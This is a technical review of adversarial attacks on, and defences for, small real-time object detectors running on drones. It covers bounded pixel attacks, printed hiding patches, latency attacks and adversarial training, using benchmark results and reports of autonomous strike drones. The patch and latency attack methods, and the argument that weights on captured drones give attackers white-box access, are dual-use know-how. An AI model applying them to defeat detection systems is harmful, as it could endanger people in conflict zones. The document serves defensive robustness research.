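# Adversarial robustness of lightweight real-time detectors on drones and edge hardware

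## Small detectors on drones and how they are attacked

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep working on inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. An object detector is a neural network that returns a box, a class and a confidence score for each object it finds in an image. It can fail by missing a truck in plain view, reporting a truck on an empty road, or finishing too late to be useful. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, carefully computed changes to an image can make neural networks fail. Drones add constraints because the detector is usually compact, with roughly ten million parameters or fewer, and runs on edge hardware, meaning a low-power computer on the aircraft.

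A larger network in a data centre would often detect objects more accurately, but the drone would need a radio link to reach it. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a study from the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that combat drones have to work where links are unreliable or absent. An enemy can jam or exploit a link, so the model has to be small enough to run on board and fast enough to keep up with combat, which narrows what it can do. The study is mainly about general-purpose AI, which it finds too slow for many fast-paced drone tasks. Detectors are among the narrow, fast models that already fit on small aircraft. According to GovAI, Nvidia's Jetson modules are the most widely fielded chips for running models on board, and Russia and China use them too.

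### From camera frame to decision

Before detection, software shrinks each camera frame to the size the network expects, commonly 640 by 640 pixels, and pads it to keep the proportions. A 1920 by 1080 frame keeps one pixel for every three in each direction, so it loses much of the fine detail in distant objects and in any pattern an attacker has printed.

The resized frame enters the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers (small filters that slide across the image). These layers turn pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers. Early layers produce fine grids that respond to edges and textures, and later layers produce coarser grids that respond to larger shapes. The neck then merges coarse and fine grids so that each has some context and some detail, and the head makes a prediction at every cell. In YOLO26, the current version of a widely used family of real-time detectors, the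 grids have 80×80, 40×40 and 20×20 cells for a 640-pixel image, which gives 8,400 predictions in total. Each prediction has four numbers for the box and one score per class.

Nearly all of these predictions are background or duplicates. The software drops any whose confidence is below a threshold (0.25 in the maker's online demo), then usually runs non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the next highest remaining box. It runs after the network has finished and takes longer when more boxes pass the threshold.

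YOLO26 can also run without NMS. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, trained the model with two heads. The one-to-many head learns from several predictions per object and needs NMS afterwards. The one-to-one head learns to produce a single box per object, so it needs no NMS, and it outputs at most 300 boxes. The paper calls the one-to-one head the default, but the current documentation from Ultralytics, the company behind the model, lists the one-to-many head as the default because it is slightly more accurate.

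A software bug can also change which detection head runs. Developers normally compile a network for a Jetson with TensorRT, Nvidia's inference software. Ultralytics' *Quick Start Guide* for Jetson boards warns that TensorRT 10.3.0, which ships with version 6 of Nvidia's Jetson software package, has a bug affecting 8-bit integer (INT8) models. A developer who asks for the NMS-free head under that version gets the one-to-many head instead. It seems safest to assume that a deployed YOLO26 runs NMS until someone has checked.

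Finally, a tracker links an object's boxes across frames into a track with a position and a velocity, which guidance software acts on. Trackers commonly keep a track for some frames after the detector loses the object, so fooling the detector in one frame achieves little. To hide a vehicle, an attacker has to fool the detector until the track expires or prevent the track from forming. Detector benchmarks normally score single images without a tracker, so they don't measure whether an attack can do either.

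Aerial images are full of small objects. Under the older training recipe, an object narrower than the spacing of the finest grid (8 pixels) could fall between cell centres and contribute nothing to training. Jocher and colleagues fixed this by enlarging the boxes of such objects when the software assigns objects to grid cells for training. The detector still trains against the true box. The fix doesn't add image detail, so a distant person still covers only a handful of pixels.

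### Model sizes, Jetson boards and the frame budget

YOLO26 came out in January 2026 and is the latest public version. Ultralytics lists its successor, YOLO27, as in final development, with no weights or launch date. The YOLO27 figures below are preliminary and come from *What Is YOLO27?*, a blog post by Roboflow, a competitor of Ultralytics. In model names, n and s stand for nano and small.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at FP32 | Weights at INT8 | mAP50-95 on COCO |
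|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26n | 2.4 million | 9.6 MB | 2.4 MB | 40.9 |
| YOLO26s | 9.5 million | 38 MB | 9.5 MB | 48.6 |
| YOLO27n (preview) | 3.0 million | 12 MB | 3.0 MB | 42.3 |
| YOLO27s (preview) | 11.8 million | 47 MB | 11.8 MB | 49.6 |

COCO is a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes. The next part explains the accuracy score. The memory figures are the parameter count multiplied by four bytes for 32-bit floating point (FP32) or one byte for INT8. Real file sizes differ somewhat. For instance, the compiled INT8 file that Ultralytics tested on the Jetson Orin Nano Super takes 5.3 MB. All of these sizes are small for a module with 8 GB of memory, where time and power are the tighter limits.

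The speed of such a model depends a lot on how much power the board may draw. On the Orin Nano Super developer kit, Ultralytics timed a model whose file size matches YOLO26n at 7.53 milliseconds per image at FP32, 4.57 at 16-bit floating point (FP16) and 3.80 at INT8. These times exclude resizing and box filtering.

Dubinsky (2026), in *YOLO26 at ~5 W* on a personal engineering site, tested detectors at lower power, which is probably closer to conditions on a drone. The test used a larger Jetson configured to emulate an Orin Nano in its 7-watt mode, and the board drew about 5 watts. At FP16, YOLO26n took 15.58 milliseconds and YOLO26s took 26.76. The timings for resizing and filtering came from a Raspberry Pi 5. These are one person's measurements on stand-in hardware, but they cover the whole process from input frame to output boxes.

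The frame budget is the time available to process one image. At 30 frames per second it is

$$\frac{1000\ \text{ms}}{30} \approx 33.3\ \text{ms}.$$

With resizing and filtering included, Dubinsky got 34.5 frames per second from YOLO26s, or 29.0 milliseconds per frame, which leaves 4.3 of the 33.3 milliseconds available at 30 frames per second. YOLO26n ran at 56.9 frames per second, or 17.6 milliseconds per frame, which leaves 15.7. If the stages run one after another, the tracker, any defence that inspects the image and any delay an attacker causes must all fit in the remaining time. A defence that takes 5 milliseconds fits with YOLO26n but not with YOLO26s. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers about 67 centimetres in one frame, so it flies that much farther on old information for every frame it skips.

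Newer boards will widen these margins slightly. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano 2 performs 78 trillion operations per second, according to The Robot Report, compared with 67 trillion for the Orin Nano Super.

### What the accuracy figures mean

A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true box closely enough. The measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

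$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

To score a class, an evaluator ranks all predictions by confidence and works down the list. Recall, the share of true objects found, rises, while precision, the share of predictions that are right, tends to fall. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. mAP50 is the mean of average precision over all classes when a prediction must have an overlap of at least 0.5 with a true object to count as right. The figures in the table are mAP50-95, a stricter measure that averages over ten overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95. A model always scores at least as high on mAP50 as on mAP50-95, so scores on the two measures can't be compared directly.

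Clean accuracy is a model's score on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is its score under a stated attack of stated strength. An attack is a search for a harmful input, and a failed search does not prove that none exists. Robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper bound, since a better attack on the same images could lower it. Some models score well only because the gradients that guide the attack have become useless, although harmful inputs still exist. This is called gradient masking, and rounding in a quantized network can cause it.

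mAP also misses things a drone operator would care about. It averages over a whole dataset, so losing one particular vehicle barely changes it. Researchers who test printed patterns often count how many times the detector missed the target instead. Benchmarks also keep nearly every candidate box. Dubinsky, for example, set the confidence threshold at 0.001 when measuring accuracy. An attack that lowers a correct box's confidence from 0.8 to 0.2 leaves the box in that benchmark, possibly at a lower rank, but a deployed system with a threshold of 0.25 loses the object. mAP also doesn't measure speed, so an attack that only slows the system down can leave it unchanged.

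### Three kinds of attack

The attack that researchers use most is the bounded pixel change. The attacker looks for a change δ to the image x that raises the detector's loss L, a measure of how wrong its output is compared with the true labels y, while no pixel value moves by more than the perturbation budget ε:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i.$$

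The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss, then nudges every value in the direction that raises it. It trims any change larger than ε and repeats, often ten times or more. With ε set to 8/255, no colour value can shift by more than 8 of its 255 levels, which a person would hardly notice. Adversarial training uses the same procedure as a defence, by training the network on the altered images.

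To carry this out, an attacker has to alter the image digitally between the lens and the detector. On a drone that processes its own video, that means running malicious code on the module or in the camera's software, or tampering with the drone before launch. Someone with that much control could replace the frame outright or switch the detector off, so they would seem to have little reason to make invisible changes, except perhaps to get past a person reviewing the footage. A drone that sends video to the ground for processing is more exposed, because an attacker could also tamper with the stream. For a self-contained drone, bounded pixel changes are mainly useful for measuring robustness. These tests are easy to run and repeat, and they allow comparisons between models, but a drop in robust accuracy under PGD does not predict what happens in the field.

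Adversarial patches are a different matter, because they need no access to the aircraft. A patch is a printed pattern that hides an object or creates a false one when someone places it in the scene. The attacker may change the pixels inside the patch as much as they like, but the pattern has to survive printing, changing light, and whatever angle and distance the camera happens to have. So the optimization averages over many simulated views. For a hiding patch P it looks roughly like this:

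$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\Big[\max_{j}\ s_j\big(A(x,P,t)\big)\Big].$$

Here A pastes the patch into image x under a random transformation t (scale, rotation, brightness), and s_j is the confidence of the j-th box on the object the attacker wants to hide. The optimization lowers the confidence of the strongest remaining detection, averaged over views.

Patches become less effective with altitude because they cover fewer pixels. A camera with a 60-degree field of view pointing straight down from 100 metres covers a strip of ground about 115 metres wide, so after resizing to 640 pixels each metre gets between five and six pixels. A one-metre patch is then smaller than a single cell of the detector's finest grid, and very little of its pattern remains. From 20 metres the same patch spans about 28 pixels. Patches should therefore matter most at low altitude or in the last seconds of an approach,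 and tests on close-range street photographs probably overstate their effect on a high-flying survey drone. Within those limits they are the most plausible of the attacks, since the attacker needs only access to the scene and a reasonable idea of the model. If the drone is a weapon, the attacker may well be someone trying to protect its target.

A latency attack tries to make the detector exceed its time budget for each frame. The attacker shapes the input so that the network produces many candidate boxes above the confidence threshold, which makes NMS take longer. The boxes can be nonsense, and the final output may even be correct, as long as it arrives late. On the YOLO26s set-up above, 4.3 milliseconds of extra work would be enough to miss a frame.

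The access a latency attack requires depends on how it is delivered. Changing pixels across the whole frame requires write access to the frame, and, as with any other digital attack, an attacker with that access has simpler options. A printed pattern is feasible in principle, but it covers only part of the view, so it can create false boxes in fewer grid cells. A physical latency attack on a drone is therefore plausible, but harder than the digital experiments suggest.

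### Why a fielded drone's model should count as leaked

All of these attacks work best in the white-box setting, where the attacker has the network itself and can compute its gradients. Without the network, the attacker has to build the attack on another model and hope that it carries over, which is called a transfer attack. White-box access is close to the normal case for drones, because they crash and the other side picks them up, though assuming it can look pessimistic for a web service.

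On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing attack drone, exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarizes an August report in the New York Times, which drew on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) gives a fuller account. Operators sent the drone toward the gas station, and onboard software then chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. Wreckage from this and other Molniya strikes on the city contained Jetson Orin modules and no radio antennas. The module was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain images loaded for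 navigation and the code that specified which objects to attack.

Network weights are distinct from terrain images and targeting code, but a detector that runs without a link must store its weights on board too. For a compact model, they take up a few megabytes or tens of megabytes, and anyone who can read the rest of an unencrypted module can presumably copy them as well. The outlets that carried the story largely repeated one newspaper's reporting, so their number does little to corroborate it. The module's presence is less surprising, since DroneXL counts the Molniya as the fourth Russian weapon family in which Ukrainian investigators have found the same Nvidia board.

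*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but that it is available through resale markets. A defender can buy one just as easily, load the recovered software, and practise attacks on it, including taking the timing measurements that a latency attack needs.

The same class of hardware has been used in a Western demonstration, though not in combat. In January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone called ALMA flew over a snow-covered Swedish test range with onboard AI from the company Scaleout Systems. It detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. The onboard computer was a Jetson Orin Nano, according to Downing's *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026). InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian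 summary of the trade press coverage, adds that people set the mission's parameters, kept a pilot on standby and had a live connection throughout. It also notes that BAE's own press release about the event did not mention the strike. The test is decent evidence that this board can run detection and target ranking, but it does not show how the system would behave without human supervision or against anyone trying to fool it.

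Encryption would make a captured module harder to read, but it can't fully protect the weights. The drone has to decrypt them to use them, and without a communications link it must also carry whatever unlocks them. GovAI suggests that leading AI companies may refuse to let their larger models run locally in combat zones because of the risk of theft.

An attacker may not need to recover a wrecked drone. The YOLO26 weights are free to download, and developers commonly start from public weights like these and train them further on their own images. If they do, anyone can build transfer attacks using the public network, which closely resembles the deployed one. A Jetson can run many different networks, so the module alone does not show whether the Molniya carried one trained this way.

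Retraining helps to some extent, because a model recovered from a captured drone is always a little out of date, and a patch made for it has to transfer to the newer network. How well it transfers has to be measured for each pair of models. Until then, it is safer to assume that the attacker knows the network, the board and any defence running on them. Testing a defence under that assumption requires adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Attacks designed without that knowledge don't show how well it would hold up after a drone is captured.

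## Adversarial training of compact detectors

In adversarial training (AT), the developer attacks the network throughout training and adjusts its weights until it gives the right answer despite the attacks. Nothing about the method has to stay secret, so it fits the assumption that the attacker already has the network. AT changes only the detector's weights and leaves its layers the same, so the detector needs no extra time in flight.

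### One training step and its cost

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the detector's loss low on average. AT looks for weights that keep it low on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem and the outer minimization is normal training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so a few steps of PGD, the attack described earlier, stand in for it. For a YOLO model, one training step with four attack steps goes like this:

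1. The software loads a batch of images with their labelled boxes, resizes them and adds random noise within the budget.
2. It alters the images with four PGD steps against the detection loss, while the weights stay fixed.
3. It runs the altered images through the network again with the original labels, and this time it updates the weights to lower the loss.

Training uses the raw predictions, without non-maximum suppression (NMS). Some recipes also include the unaltered images in the last step to preserve clean accuracy.

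Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. A batch with K attack steps therefore needs K + 1 pairs of passes, compared with one in ordinary training. With four attack steps, a training run that would normally take 10 hours takes about 50.

A variant called FreeAT avoids most of this extra computation by using each backward pass to compute the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. It shows the network the same batch several times in a row while the perturbation builds up, and cuts the number of epochs (passes through the dataset) to match. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) compared FreeAT with full ten-step training on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 classes. The detector was Faster R-CNN, a large model that first proposes regions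 and then classifies them. Under attack, FreeAT reached 32.2 mAP50, while full training reached 32.4 and used about ten times the compute. A developer with enough compute to train a compact detector can probably train it adversarially too, but the loss of accuracy on clean images is harder to avoid.

### Losses that pull in different directions

An image classifier gives one label per image, so an attack on it has one thing to get wrong. A detector's loss has several parts:

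$$L = L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{objectness}}.$$

The class and box parts of the loss measure errors in labels and positions, respectively. Objectness is the network's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object. YOLOv4 and other older YOLO versions predict it separately, while recent versions include it in the class scores.

The parts of the detection loss share one backbone and one set of pixels. Brightening a pixel may make the box worse but the label better, in which case the two gradients partly cancel when summed. The resulting attack is weaker than it could be, and a network that trains on weak attacks learns little from them. The parts can also differ greatly in size. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) points out that one part can grow without limit during adversarial training and dominate the others, so it caps each one.

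Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, measured the conflict and proposed the first widely used fix, multi-task training (MTD). For each image, MTD makes one attack that raises only the class loss and another that raises only the box loss. It then trains on whichever gives the higher total loss:

$$\bar{x} = \arg\max_{x' \in \{x_{\text{class}},\ x_{\text{box}}\}} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big).$$

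Zhang and Wang tested MTD on SSD, an early single-stage detector, using PASCAL VOC images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The standard model scored 72.1 mAP50 on clean images and 1.5 under an attack on the class loss. Plain adversarial training on the combined loss raised the attacked score to 18.3, and MTD raised it to 29.1. But MTD lowered the clean score by 24 points, to 48.0. Zhang and Wang list small objects among the cases where the hardened models still failed, which is a bad sign for aerial images.

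MTD leaves out objectness. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Choi and Tian, 2022) showed that attacks on objectness did the most damage to YOLOv4. On KITTI, a set of road scenes filmed from a car, a ten-step attack with a budget of 4/255 lowered the score from a clean 80.1 mAP50 by about 3 points when it targeted the class loss, 4 when it targeted the box loss and 52 when it targeted objectness. The likely reason is that YOLOv4 computes its class and box losses only for boxes that match a real object. Attacking either loss has little direct influence on whether the network reports an object, whereas attacking objectness can produce many false boxes on an empty road.

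Choi and Tian's objectness-aware training adds a third candidate attack, aimed at objectness, and trains on the strongest of the three together with the clean image. Under the objectness attack on KITTI, the standard model scored 28.4, MTD 36.1 and the three-way method 42.3. Training on objectness attacks alone scored higher still, at 49.4. On a traffic-related subset of COCO, the ranking changed, with the three-way method at 34.8 and plain AT on the total loss effectively tied at 34.6. Choi and Tian do not report the hardened models' scores on clean images, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown.

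Some of the conflict that Choi and Tian found may not occur in newer networks such as YOLO26. YOLO26 has no separate objectness output, and its class loss covers background cells as well as objects, so an attack on that loss can create or erase detections directly. The conflict between class and box losses remains.

### Stronger tests and robust backbones

Several of these early results looked worse under stronger attacks. Li and colleagues re-tested published methods with 20 attack steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget, where earlier work had used steps as large as the whole budget. On SSD under the class-loss attack, MTD lost its earlier advantage over plain AT, scoring 19.6 mAP50 against 20.7. However, the training runs also differed, since Zhang and Wang had trained from scratch and Li and colleagues started from an already trained detector.

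RobustDet, from *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), did far worse. It uses an extra module to tell clean images from attacked ones and process them differently, and it had seemed to offer robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Its reported score under attack was 41.5, but when Li and colleagues attacked the released weights with the same budget and changed only the step size, the score fell to 0.7. The module recognized large perturbation steps but missed small ones. When a detector is reported to gain a lot of robustness while keeping its clean accuracy, it is worth checking how strong the attacks in the evaluation were.

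Starting with an adversarially trained backbone did help. Developers normally start with a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and then train the whole detector on a smaller set of images annotated with boxes. Earlier work applied AT only in that second stage, while Li and colleagues also used a backbone that had gone through AT on ImageNet. The table shows their results for Faster R-CNN on COCO with a budget of 4/255 and an attack on the class loss.

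| Training | Clean mAP50 | Attacked mAP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2 | 0.1 |
| AT from an ordinary backbone | 41.2 | 18.6 |
| AT from a robust backbone | 49.3 | 25.5 |

The robust backbone improved both columns, which is unusual in this field. Li and colleagues suggest that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, so it is best to damp it early. Adversarial training also needs a lot of data, and ImageNet supplies more than detection datasets do. With an ordinary backbone, robust accuracy levelled off well below these results even after much longer training on the detection task.

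The second stage of training can also undo much of the robustness gained in the first. In their PASCAL VOC experiments, Li and colleagues trained the backbone at a tenth of the normal learning rate to preserve its robustness, and the detector scored 32.2 under attack. At the full rate, with the same optimizer, the score fell to 21.2. A developer who fine-tunes a robust backbone on aerial images in the usual way could lose much of the benefit without noticing, because clean test scores would not reveal the loss.

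Even the best result in the table comes with a 13-point loss of accuracy on clean images, and small objects fare much worse than the average. Under attack, the detector with the robust backbone scored 22.2 on large objects and 5.6 on small ones by the stricter mAP50-95 measure. COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels. A car seen from 100 metres through the 60-degree camera described earlier is about 25 pixels long, so most of what a survey drone looks for falls in the category where the detector is weakest.

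### Training against printed patterns

All the adversarial training discussed so far used faint changes across the whole image, which are hard to deliver to a drone that processes its video onboard. It is unclear whether such training helps against patches. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack objective, budget and loss, and may not transfer well to unseen attacks.

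Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained on patches and faint noise together. Their method, patch-based composite adversarial training, builds each training image in stages. It gives each labelled object a 50 percent chance of receiving a square patch, at a random position near the object's centre. Random placement matters because a patch in a fixed spot would give away where the box is. The software then divides the square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the half where the loss gradient is largest, since changes there do the most damage. For a square box the kept pieces cover about 8 percent of the object. Finally it adds noise over the whole image:

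$$x_{\text{adv}} = \text{Apply}(\delta_p \odot M,\ x) + \delta_g, \qquad |\delta_p| \le \tfrac{64}{255}, \quad |\delta_g| \le \tfrac{4}{255}.$$

Here M is the mask that keeps the chosen pieces, δ_p is the patch and δ_g is the noise. FreeAT reduces the computation needed for training, and the detector starts from a robust ResNet-50 backbone. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for adversarial training with noise alone.

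The main tests used three published attacks that hide people from detectors. AdvPatch is a printed square, and AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover a person's clothing. The attacker had full access to each hardened model. The figures are mAP50 for the person class on Faster R-CNN. The first two columns use photographs from the INRIA Person dataset, and the last two use rendered people on real backgrounds.

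| Training | Clean | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| AT with noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

(The paper also prints 63.3 for PBCAT against AdvTexture in a separate comparison, without explaining the difference.)

Training on faint noise alone helped against all three attacks, even though it involves no patches. Ten defences that do not use adversarial training, such as filters that find patches and blank them out, all scored below 7 against the clothing patterns. More surprisingly, in the experiment that removed parts of the method, training on square patches alone scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly worse than no defence. Adding noise raised this to 72.8, which suggests that the method needs both, and choosing the pieces by gradient raised it to 77.6.

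The results are less even on other detectors. The undefended FCOS, a single-stage detector closer in design to YOLO, already scored 53.9 against AdvPatch. Noise-only AT lowered that score to 29.9, while PBCAT raised it by only four points, to 58.0. PBCAT's gain against AdvTexture was much larger, from 0.0 to 55.1. Defences therefore need to be tested again on each new architecture.

PBCAT's drop of less than one point on clean images also warrants some caution, because it was measured on photographs in which the standard model detects people almost perfectly, leaving little room to see damage. Detecting 80 classes in cluttered COCO scenes is harder, and noise-only AT starting from the same kind of backbone lowered clean accuracy there by 13 points.

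None of the PBCAT experiments used a YOLO model. Li and colleagues explain that successful adversarial training of detectors requires an adversarially pretrained backbone, and that no robust weights were available for YOLO's custom backbones. They considered training such a backbone on ImageNet outside the scope of their work, but expected PBCAT to help YOLO models if someone did.

The evidence suggests that AT without a robust backbone gives up a good deal of clean and robust accuracy, but "requires" is a little strong, since Zhang and Wang got some protection for YOLOv3 without one, as did Choi and Tian for YOLOv4. The lack of robust backbones for compact detectors doesn't look permanent either. Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet normally uses two or three attack steps, which takes three or four times as much compute as ordinary pretraining, but a compact YOLO backbone is small. ResNet-50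 alone has about 23 million parameters, more than twice as many as the whole of YOLO26s. That difference is also a reason not to assume that PBCAT's results would carry over, since a small network may be less robust even with good pretraining.

### New patches against a hardened YOLO

A simpler approach is to make patches in advance and paste them into the training images. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, tried this on YOLOv10b, a mid-sized model larger than the family's nano and small versions. In successive rounds, they optimized new patches against the current detector, then retrained a detector for 100 epochs on COCO with those patches pasted onto people. Each person in the training images had a 25 percent chance of carrying a patch.

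Clean accuracy hardly changed. Average precision for people, on the stricter 50-95 measure, fell from 0.59 to 0.58, then held steady or recovered through five rounds. Plain grey squares that hid part of a person lowered average precision to 0.52, which is the fair baseline for judging how much harm an adversarial pattern does beyond blocking the view.

In the simplest version, with one new patch per round, new adversarial patches still lowered the score by a further 0.10 on average, to about 0.42, and by up to 0.16, to about 0.36. Only half the people in the test images carried a patch, so the effect on those who did was larger than these averages suggest. Training on three patches per round helped against the latest patches, but the detector became worse at handling those from the round before. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set fixed this, and later detectors did better on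 average. None of the versions fully restored the score to its level with grey squares, and Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently against such patches.

The low clean cost and the weak protection probably have the same cause. Proper AT computes a fresh attack at every step against the weights as they are at that moment. Whatever feature the network relies on, the next attack goes after it, and the network has to give up features that are useful on clean images but easy to manipulate. That is expensive in clean accuracy. Pre-made patches replace the inner maximization with a short fixed list:

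$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,P\in\{P_1,\dots,P_m\}}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(A(x,P,t)),\,y\big)\Big].$$

As before, A pastes patch P into image x under a random placement t. The network can lower this loss by learning to ignore m particular patterns. Three quarters of the people in the training images carry no patch, so training does little to change how the network recognizes them. The network keeps most of its old features, which preserves its clean accuracy but also lets an attacker exploit those features with a pattern outside the m it was trained on.

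This explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it separately from other possible causes. Bayer and colleagues warn that their training patches were larger than the ones in the attack (75 to 90 percent of a person's shorter side, compared with 30 to 60 percent when they optimized the attack patches). They also optimized the patches on INRIA photographs but trained the detectors on COCO. Training that matched the attack more closely might have protected the detectors better.

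Attackers can also adapt faster than drone operators. One patch took about 3.5 hours to optimize on a single RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. Someone who recovers a hardened model from a crashed drone could have a new patch the same day, while the operator has to retrain the detector and update every aircraft.

### Hardening a detector with few aerial images

Most of these methods assume tens of thousands of labelled images. Aerial projects often have a few hundred, because someone has to label images by hand for each site's altitude, camera angle and light. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used fewer than 1,000. The team first tried fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial training, but found it highly unstable and left it out of their results.

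One alternative to adversarial training (AT) drops the inner maximization, so strictly speaking it is data augmentation inspired by AT. The first of its three training phases is normal fine-tuning with simulated weather. In the second, the software paints everything outside the labelled boxes black, so that the network can't rely on the background, and puts a patch of random pixels on each car. By then the network may have learned that anything not black is a car, so the third phase mixes the original backgrounds back in. All three phases use box labels that the developer already has.

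The data came from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), an earlier project that attacked car detectors with printed patches. The dataset includes 843 images of a side street from a fixed overhead camera (780 for training and 63 for testing) and images of a car park from a drone moving at a fixed height of 60 metres. The attacker puts one patch on the roof of a car. This is either a transfer patch, which targets the detector before any fine-tuning, or a defence-aware patch, which targets the hardened model. The main detector was YOLOv3, which has more than 60 million parameters. The table shows each model's average confidence for the true cars.

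| Test | Fine-tuning only | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Street, clean | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, transfer patch | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, defence-aware patch | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Street, printed transfer patch | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Drone car park, clean | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Drone car park, transfer patch | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Drone car park, defence-aware patch | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| YOLOv11n, clean | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| YOLOv11n, transfer patch | 0.55 | 0.68 |

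These gains are large, and they hold for printed patches. Average confidence is informative for a deployed detector because, at the common threshold of 0.5, the detector reports a car with a confidence of 0.62 but misses one with 0.14.

But an operator cannot tell from average confidence how many cars the detector missed. The average of 0.62 had a standard deviation of 0.20, so if the scores were roughly bell-shaped, about a quarter of the cars would still have scored below 0.5. Confidence also does not account for false alarms, and a model can raise it by scoring everything higher. For example, after the phase with black backgrounds alone, ARMOR's intermediate model had a confidence of 0.59 under the defence-aware patch, close to the final figure, but its average precision was only 0.30 because it falsely detected cars all over the background.

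Under the defence-aware patch on the street, average precision, which depends on how the detector ranks its boxes, was 0.97 for ARMOR and 0.95 for plain fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model gave the cars lower confidence scores but still ranked nearly all of them above everything else in the scene. On that street, lowering the threshold would have recovered most of them with few false alarms. It might not work elsewhere, since the test images show the same street as the training images and most of the models scored 1.00 on clean images. Still, ARMOR's benefit lies mostly in keeping cars above a fixed threshold, and there is little sign that it separates cars from background much better than fine-tuning does.

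Changing the attack can also lower the defence-aware score. Wang and colleagues tried five variations, and the most effective, starting the patch from random pixels instead of the transfer patch, lowered ARMOR's confidence from 0.62 to 0.48. That is still well above the 0.14 to 0.30 recorded for the other defences under the original attack. Wang and colleagues attribute ARMOR's gain to internal features that more closely reflect what matters about cars, but the evidence for this is weaker. One of their measures, the effective number of dimensions in those features, fell from 1.74 to 1.64, with standard deviations above 0.5 for both.

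ARMOR is also less confident than plain fine-tuning under motion blur when no patch is present, which matters for drones. To test this safely, the researchers filmed palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors. Without a patch, ARMOR's confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for plain fine-tuning. With a printed patch, ARMOR's confidence was higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.23. Training that ties the network closely to a car's appearance seems to make it more sensitive to changes in that appearance.

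YOLOv11n is the only compact detector in the study. It has about 3 million parameters and takes up 5 MB, so it is the kind of network a drone would carry. Its test was also the easiest, using a patch made for YOLOv3, which is about twenty times larger. Fine-tuning alone kept its confidence at 0.55, so the patch did not transfer very well in the first place. Wang and colleagues did not attack the hardened YOLOv11n directly, although a direct attack is the test that matters most for a drone that an attacker may capture.

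### How much work exists on drone datasets

Searches of the preprint literature found no study that adversarially trains a nano or small detector on VisDrone or UAVDT, two standard public datasets for detection from drones. Journal articles or unpublished industry work may exist, but active research on this topic would probably have produced some preprints. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) briefly discusses adversarial attacks and calls for stronger defences, but it names no adversarially trained drone detector.

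*Delving into Robust Object Detection from Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2019) reports better results on UAVDT from "adversarial losses", which train a detector's features to carry no information about altitude, viewing angle or weather. The term can mislead, because these losses help with natural variation and the study includes no attacks on the detector.

Adversarial training has been applied to small YOLO models outside aerial imagery. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, compares a different defence with baselines that include an adversarially trained YOLO-small on COCO. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) uses adversarial training to defend YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 against latency attacks. The missing step is to apply these methods to small objects seen from above.

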